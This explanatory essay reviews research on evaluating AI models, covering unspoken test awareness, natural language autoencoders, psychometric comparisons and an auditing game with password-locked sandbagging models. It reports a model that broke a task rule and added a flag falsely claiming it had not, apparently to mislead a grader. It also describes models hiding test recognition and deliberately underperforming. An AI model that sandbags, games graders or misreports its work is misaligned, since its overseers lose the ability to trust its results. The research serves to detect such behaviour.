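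That condition is hard to check. Steering may stop a model from mentioning a test without stopping it from recognizing one, and Hobbhahn worries that every method of reducing awareness could merely make it less visible. In Donnelly and colleagues' model, steering away from awareness reduced how often the symbol appeared on MMLU only from 99.7% to 90.6%, whereas telling the model plainly that it was not being evaluated reduced it to 0.1%. Steering alone would therefore have left most of the recognition in place. A steering direction may also represent something different in another model. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four steering methods from Claude system cards on the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5. Only one worked, and it changed harmfulness as well as awareness.

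### Turning activations into text

Probes and steering need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that does not, which they developed at Anthropic. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first turns an activation into a few short passages of English, and the second tries to recover the activation from the English alone. Training rewards them for a close match:

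> share recovered = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations)

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect score is 1. The published autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The reward doesn't require the English to be true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text. This gave the passages a readable style that mostly lasted through later training.

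Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version sometimes replied in Russian to a user writing in English. The decoded text suggested that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker early on. The researchers therefore suspected, and then found, training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers. In an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for a programming task forbade macros, a kind of shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a flag stating that it hadn't. Its output didn't mention a grader, but the decoded text described the flag as a way to mislead one.

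Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken recognition of a test by decoding the activations at 50 random tokens from each response into text. They counted a transcript as aware if any of the 50 decoded texts referred to a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues give the rates as about 26% for SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive coding and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

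The 5% cut-off is close to the rate of false alarms. In real programming sessions, the method flagged 2 transcripts out of 50, both about designing evaluations. With a sample this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result just above 5% may be noise. The 26% for SWE-bench Verified is much more convincing. Small errors also add up, because the method flags a transcript if any one of 50 tokens qualifies. If the decoder wrongly referred to a test for one token in a thousand, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts, and at two in a thousand, almost 10%.

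### How Anthropic checked the decoded text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check directly whether a model had recognised a test, so they checked whether the decoded awareness changed when recognition should have changed. It was generally higher in evaluations than in real use. It rose in all six evaluations in which they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, for example by turning a chemistry question into a message from someone puzzled by a laboratory result. Decoded awareness was equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences could have been due to chance.

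The three checks support one another because they have different weaknesses. Evaluations differ from real use in layout, and the original prompts differ from the rewritten ones in the same way, so a decoder that merely described the layout could pass both of those checks. That would not explain a pass on the steering check, because steering leaves the prompt unchanged. However, adding a direction that represents evaluation may make the decoder mention evaluation even if its text is inaccurate on ordinary activations. This effect cannot explain the results of the other two checks.

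In the blackmail scenario, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, which gave a rare chance to check the decoded text against a known answer. The decoded text showed awareness less often than the model's own words did, partly because only 50 tokens were sampled from responses of several thousand. But it showed no awareness even for tokens right next to the written remark, so the method can miss recognition entirely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using it to compare conditions, not to estimate how often a model recognises a test.

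### Plausible but wrong text

Decoded text often contains false statements. For a passage about a Korean dynasty, it might name a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than details, and that true statements were more likely to recur from one token to the next. They could check only statements about the text the model was reading, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for statements about what a model suspects.

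*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a wrong description can let the second model recover the activation as well as a right one can. Recovery shows that the English contains enough information to identify the activation, but a distinctive label is enough for that, much as a nickname can identify someone without describing them.

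*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a related experiment that supports this. Text from a similar decoder picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although simple probes classified the same activations better. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues changed the training so that the text had to predict the whole range of activations it might fit. This curbed the growth of false statements in three families of open-weight models. The new method doesn't fully answer Šekrst and Geld, because it still rewards text for fitting activations rather than for being true.

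The objection weakens any conclusion drawn from a single passage. It matters less for the comparisons above, because we wouldn't expect a misleading label to appear less often when a test is made more realistic. The Russian example shows that the safest way to use decoded text is to treat it as a source of suspicions and confirm them by other means.

### Explaining a fall in mentions

Donnelly and colleagues report that recent system cards show mentions of being tested falling between releases, though Vishwarupe and colleagues still cite a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. A lower rate can make test results look more trustworthy than they are. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned evaluation so often. If the next model recognised just as many tests but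 did not mention them, evaluators would lose that warning even though the results would be no more reliable.

Each cause of a fall should leave a different trace in a second measurement:

| Possible cause | What a second measurement should show |
|---|---|
| The newer model recognises fewer tests | It also identifies fewer when asked |
| The tests have become more realistic | The older model mentions the new tests less often too |
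| Training has discouraged the remarks | Mentions fall, but the model identifies as many tests when asked |
| The model writes less reasoning | Mentions recover when it reasons at the older model's length |

The UK AI Security Institute's figures count against the first cause for Opus 4.6, which identified far more tests when asked. They don't show whether training or shorter reasoning made it mention tests less. Anthropic could find out by running the same tests on checkpoints from the model's training, as Heidari and colleagues did with Olmo, and recording the length of the reasoning at each checkpoint. If mentions dropped at one stage of training while the reasoning stayed the same length, that stage would be the likely cause.

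Decoded text is harder to compare across models because each model normally gets its own autoencoder, so a difference between Opus 4.6 and its successor could come from the decoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw autoencoders transfer well between versions of one model, but they did not study this carefully. Using one decoder on several checkpoints would avoid the problem, as long as it recovered their activations about equally well.

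## How inspecting and altering a model changes the comparison with other fields

Anti-doping testers face a similar problem to evaluators when an athlete's blood changes, because altitude and illness can alter some of the same markers as doping. They solve it with knowledge of the human body that has no equivalent for language models. But evaluators can inspect and alter a model in ways that would be impossible with an athlete.

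### Drug tests and blood markers in sport

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes bone marrow produce more red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Some endurance athletes inject a synthetic version. A laboratory can test for the drug itself, but the body clears it quickly. If half of a dose disappears every six hours, only 1/4,096 remains after three days.

The effects on the blood last longer, since red cells live for about four months. Since 2009 the World Anti-Doping Agency's *athlete biological passport* has followed these effects through repeated blood samples. Two of its markers are the concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries the oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly made. The passport also combines them:

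> OFF-score = haemoglobin in grams per litre − 60 × √(percentage of new red cells)

The figures below are invented, but the markers move in realistic directions.

| Situation | Haemoglobin (g/L) | New red cells | OFF-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual level | 150 | 1.00% | 90 |
| While taking EPO | 160 | 2.25% | 70 |
| Two weeks after stopping EPO | 165 | 0.25% | 135 |
| Dehydrated | 160 | 1.00% | 100 |
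| A week after returning from altitude | 157 | 0.64% | 109 |
| Recovering from internal bleeding | 135 | 2.25% | 45 |

Haemoglobin alone could not distinguish dehydration from EPO, since it was 160 in both cases. But dehydration only removes water from the blood, so the share of new red cells stays the same, whereas EPO raises it by making the marrow produce more of them. When the athlete stops taking EPO, the body has more red cells than it needs, so the marrow makes fewer new ones. A return from altitude has the same effect on a smaller scale, so testers also need to know where the athlete has been.

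The two kinds of test also cover different periods. If an athlete stopped taking EPO two weeks ago, testers would expect an abnormal blood profile and no drug in the urine. The two results are consistent, and testers can use the blood profile to decide whom to test for the drug more often.

The passport compares athletes mainly with themselves. Suppose average haemoglobin levels vary between clean athletes with a standard deviation of 10 g/L, and one athlete's readings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 5 g/L. Before the first sample, the range that covers 99% of clean readings extends 29 g/L on either side of the population average. After four samples, it extends only about 14 g/L on either side of the athlete's own estimated average. One clean reading in a hundred would still fall outside the range, so experts review the whole profile before anyone brings a case.

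### Where the comparison with doping fails

Developers usually leave a released model's weights unchanged, so a model that has memorized leaked test answers can reproduce them as well after a year as at release. Training the next version may weaken the memorization, but how much depends on the new training material. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the strength of the memorization when the leak happened, or assume that the memorization has faded by the next release.

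Retraining can also change how a proxy relates to an ability, so a relationship that held for one model may not hold for the next. EPO stimulates bone marrow in the same way today as it did in 2009. In contrast, the experiment with the § symbol showed that a language model trained on edited reasoning can mention tests half as often while still recognising nearly all of them.

The personal baseline is also weaker for models. Four successive versions of a model may differ in size, training data and design, so they are more like samples from four relatives than four samples from one athlete. Checkpoints from a single training run are closer to repeated samples from one athlete, but training may change both the ability and the proxy from one checkpoint to the next.

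### Abilities inferred from many people

Psychologists have no chemical test for reasoning ability, so they infer abilities from patterns in test scores across many people. If people who do well at number sequences also tend to do well at logic puzzles, a *factor model* explains this with an ability that contributes to both scores:

> test score = (weight of ability 1 × ability 1) + (weight of ability 2 × ability 2) + … + error specific to that test

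Freiesleben recommends the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities as a starting point for language models. The theory has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and one general factor at the top. He admits that abilities in a language model may be related to each other differently.

One reason to expect a difference is that models vary widely in size, the number of weights they contain. Kearns fitted a factor model to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks. The largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared and was the most heavily weighted factor for 15 of them. It looked like general intelligence, but model size, which was not included in the factor model, explained 47% of its variation. Kearns concluded that the factor mostly stood in for size.

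That is a slight overstatement, since size explained only about half of the factor's variation. Size also explained only part of the correlation between tasks, which averaged 0.64 before he removed the effect of size and 0.48 after.

His remedy is to treat size as a cause of the abilities:

> size → abilities → test scores

He also replaced straight lines with S-shaped curves, because scores flatten near the top and at the level of guessing. The dominant factor disappeared, and the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. They differed in a plausible way. The first improved in fairly small models and mattered most for simple tasks such as counting objects, while the third appeared mainly in the largest models and mattered most for tasks with many steps.

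However, the curves seem to account for most of this result. A version with the curves but without size produced nearly the same factors, with shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size did improve the balance between the model's fit and its complexity. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors. Kearns's model predicted scores on unseen tasks slightly better than an earlier method, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64).

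A larger model may really be more capable, so a gain from size, unlike a gain from a leak, is not an error to subtract when explaining a higher score. But an evaluator could mislabel the gain "reasoning" when every ability rose together. Comparing the new model's scores with those expected at its size would show which abilities rose unusually far, but the companies with the strongest models seldom publish how large those models are.

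Patterns across many test-takers may also be a poor guide to how any one of them changes. Skilled typists tend to be both faster and more accurate than beginners, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes. Similarly, two abilities that rise together across thousands of models need not rise together when a developer retrains a single model.

There are also fewer independent models than the totals suggest. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) warns that its 25 models include families with the same training data and methods. If there were five families of five and two models in one family had a correlation of 0.8, then:

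> effective number of models = 25 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 6

### Whether a test means the same for people and models

Before comparing people's scores with models' scores, researchers need to know that the test measures the same thing in both. Psychologists call this *measurement invariance*. It requires that a person and a model with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that without evidence of this, a model's score on a human test does not mean what it would for a person.

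Personality questionnaires show how badly this can fail. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, compared 56 models with 20,993 people. Their questionnaire measured each trait with statements worded in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. Someone who worries a lot should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who tends to choose high numbers whatever the statement will agree with both. The two tendencies can be separated:

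> trait = midpoint + (average on "worry" items − average on "cool" items) ÷ 2
>
> bias = (average on "worry" items + average on "cool" items) ÷ 2 − midpoint

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who averages 4 on "worry" items and 2 on reverse-worded items has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that averages 4 on both kinds of item has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. A questionnaire with only "worry" items would give the person and the model the same score of 4.

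Most of the models resembled the second case. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every statement. The bias was smaller in commercial models but did not disappear.

These were tests of personality and attitudes to risk, where no answer is correct, so the percentages do not apply to tests of ability. A similar bias could still affect multiple-choice tests if a model favours one letter. An evaluator can check for this by moving the correct answers to different letters, which is the same idea as writing statements in opposite directions.

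### Whether a test means the same for different models

A test question can also favour one family of models over another. Psychologists look for such questions by comparing groups of equal ability. If two groups do equally well overall but one does much better on a particular question, that question may depend on something other than ability, such as familiarity with a format. The method works only if researchers can match the groups on ability. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that matching is hard for translated tests, because the language changes how well a model performs overall.

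Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, tested whether such questions affect rankings. They took the results of five families of open models on five benchmarks and removed the half of the questions where results depended most on a model's family. They kept the balance of subjects and difficulty the same, and chose which questions to remove using models from different owners than the models they ranked.

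The overall rankings hardly changed, but on four of the benchmarks, 31–47% of the pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other swapped places. A shorter test is also noisier, so Zheng and Yang repeated the exercise with random halves of the same make-up, and typically only 11–25% of the pairs swapped. On the fifth benchmark, removing the family-dependent questions made no more difference than removing random ones.

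A lead of less than one point over a rival's model is therefore weak evidence of greater ability. Comparing two models from the same family is safer but has a similar problem, since close pairs within a family also swapped places about 10 percentage points more often than with random halves. No family gained consistently across the benchmarks, so evaluators can't fix this by adjusting one family's scores. The removed questions may also be fair, since one family may really be better at the particular skill they require.

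### Experiments that only models allow

*The Human Substitution Test as a Terminal Diagnosis for AI Evaluations* suggests imagining a clever person with their own agenda in place of the model and asking whether the evaluation would still work. A translation exam would, because a translator has no reason to hide their skill, but a test of whether an employee will steal would not, so employers rely on cameras and audits. The essay also lists reasons models are easier to test than people, including that evaluators can look inside them, control what they know and run the same test many times.

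Unlike a person retaking an exam, a fresh copy of a model doesn't remember the questions unless the test software gives it a memory. An evaluator can therefore run the same question on a hundred fresh copies to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Evaluators can also give two copies versions of a test that differ in one detail, to see how that detail affects the same model. However, repeating a question doesn't show how the model would do on other questions.

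A saved model is also more useful than a stored blood sample, which runs out and contains only what was in the blood that day. An evaluator who invents a better test in June can give it to January's model. If January's model retakes January's test and its score changes, the cause must be the test, the software or chance, provided the developer has not put a different model behind the same name.

The essay also gives reasons why models may become harder to test than people. A model might detect statistical patterns or odd timings that a person would miss. Separate copies might influence one another through files or other traces in a shared environment. A realistic test of complex work needs a convincing history, working tools and current news, any of which could reveal that it is a test.

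### A game of finding hidden ability

A model may score low because it lacks an ability or because it is *sandbagging*, which means hiding the ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well evaluators can tell the difference. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models for another team to examine. Three were honest. The other two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers check what the models could really do. One of these, Cedar, underperformed on many tests, and the other, Oak, only on computer-security puzzles. The first team also gave Oak and two of the honest models odd habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the examiners.

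For comparison, the examiners had a weaker model that they knew to be honest. They first spent up to 160 hours examining the five models without training them. They were right to suspect Oak but misclassified the other four. They suspected all three honest models, and reported that they were confident that only Cedar, which was not honest, was fit to deploy.

They then had 80 hours in which they could also train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one of the honest models, but they wrongly cleared Oak because they ran out of time to train it on the security puzzles. They judged two of the five models correctly, and tossing a coin would typically get two or three right.

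Taylor and colleagues also analysed the methods after the game, when they knew the answers. The table includes those results.

| Method | Hidden ability it detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Some signs in Oak, none in Cedar | Many, even for a model that was a copy of the trusted one with inactive layers added |
| Trying different prompts | An 8-point gain for Oak on the security puzzles, little for Cedar | Honest models gained as much, sometimes from irrelevant prompts |
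| Probes for deception | Higher scores for Cedar on many tests, nothing useful for Oak | Double negatives raised the scores of an honest model |
| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Cedar during the game, Oak in the later analysis | Two honest models, including the trusted one, each gained 10 points on a test after training on an answer from it |
| Training on a different test | Cedar but not Oak | The trusted model also gained 10 points |
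| Training to stop refusals | Neither | No gains in honest models |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Slightly larger gains where the models underperformed | The same models also gained with the password, when they had nothing to hide |

The game used too few models and examiners to estimate how often each method works. Examiners did much better in an easier trial game, where they caught one of two underperforming models by reading transcripts and wrongly accused none of the honest ones. Models that start sandbagging on their own might also be easier to catch than Cedar and Oak, which the first team had trained to sandbag without reasoning about it in writing.

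### Why training can teach the missing skill

Training on one correct answer was the best method in the game, but it overstated Oak's hidden capability. Oak scored 13 percentage points higher on the security puzzles with the password, but about 35 points higher after training.

> gain from training = hidden ability revealed + new skill learned + error

If the password revealed everything Oak could already do, roughly 22 of the 35 points came from the other two terms. Otherwise, some of those 22 points may be ability that Oak already had but wasn't using even with the password.

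Training adjusts a model's weights to make the correct answer more likely. This can raise the score by weakening a habit of failing on purpose, but also by teaching the model how to use a tool, which format the test expects or how to approach the problem. The clearest case was noughts and crosses, where training took most models close to 100%. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

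A single example limits how much a model can learn. If a model starts answering hundreds of varied chemistry questions correctly after being given one solution, the chemistry knowledge was probably already in the model. A gain on the security puzzles is harder to interpret, because they all require the same few tools and one example can show how to use them.

The examiners also trained each model repeatedly on the one example and kept the stage with the highest score, which favours lucky results. If ten equally good stages had independent random errors of 3 points each, the highest-scoring one would look about 4.6 points better than it was. Choosing the stage on one set of questions and scoring it on another would remove this bias.

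An evaluator can estimate the effect of learning by giving the same training to a model known to be honest. The trusted model was a poor match for Oak because it was much weaker and might learn at a different rate. An earlier version of the same model would often be a better comparison. In an invented example, the old version scores 40% on a test and the new one 55%. After the same brief training, they score 54% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 6, which suggests that much of the original rise came from the new version being better at showing what it could do. But the old version may also have learned more from the training because it had more to learn.

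A model may still be hiding ability even if training doesn't raise its score. Oak showed no gain on the security puzzles after training on other tests. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides its ability in pursuit of a goal. Such a model might perform well whenever it detects signs of training, then underperform again elsewhere.

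They recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging without trying to prove that it occurred. That makes sense for safety decisions, especially if outsiders will be able to train the model themselves. But this training doesn't fully explain a change between versions, because the score after training reflects both what the model could already do and what it has just learned.

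Changing one part of the model may be less likely than training to teach a new skill. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) edited the activations of password-locked models and recovered as much hidden ability as training did, without changing any weights. An earlier comparison had found that steering activations did not work. An edit developed using one set of questions also worked on another, as we would expect if it removed a general block on performance.

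*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looked for attention heads, the components that carry information between different parts of a text, that could be altered to reveal hidden ability. It found some where the change had little effect on the accuracy of honest answers, which addresses the false alarms in the auditing game more directly. However, both studies used models that researchers had made or instructed to underperform, so the researchers knew there was something to find. A blind test like the auditing game would show how often these edits raise suspicion about honest models.

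### Several measures from one network

A urine test for EPO and a count of new red cells rely on different chemistry, so a fault in one laboratory method is unlikely to affect the other. But a model's test answers, its statements about itself and its written reasoning all come from the same weights. If training has taught a model to appear weak at biology, it may produce wrong answers, claims to know little biology and reasoning full of ordinary-looking mistakes. An evaluator who counts these as three independent signs of low ability will be far too confident.

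The model Cedar had learned to imitate a weaker model, and the mistakes in its answers and reasoning looked like the weaker model's honest ones. Inspecting Cedar's internals helped distinguish the two, because probes gave it unusually high scores for deception.

But a signal that evaluators can read inside a model does not necessarily affect what the model does. For example, a model's activations may reveal how long a question is even if the length makes no difference to the answer. At noughts and crosses, the probes gave Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when its training made it blunder, so they were not simply detecting a decision to lose. Evaluators could use steering to test whether the signal the probes detected affects how Cedar plays.

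Evaluators cannot yet find a broad ability such as reasoning inside two versions of a model and compare how much of it each has. According to Freiesleben, researchers have mostly found mechanisms for narrow concepts and tasks, such as a particular city, a landmark or addition.

### Access for outside evaluators

An outside evaluator with an ordinary paid account can rerun prompts and read whatever text the company returns. The evaluator needs the weights or the developer's help to read activations, edit components or compare unreleased checkpoints. Developers of open models release the weights, but seldom every checkpoint. Some companies let customers train the company's models through a service, but control what training is allowed.

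In the auditing game, examiners with only a paid account could have used just transcripts and prompts, which missed Cedar and cast suspicion on honest models. The actual examiners had more access even in their first stage, because they had the weights. They also had the access they needed to train Oak on the right test, but not enough time.

A developer could run the training test for an outside evaluator without handing over the weights. The evaluator would supply one worked example and keep the other questions secret until training had finished. The developer would give the old and new versions the same training and return each version's scores from before and after. The evaluator would still have to trust the developer to run the right models and report every result. An independent observer inside the company could check this, or a second evaluator could repeat the test later on the saved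 versions.
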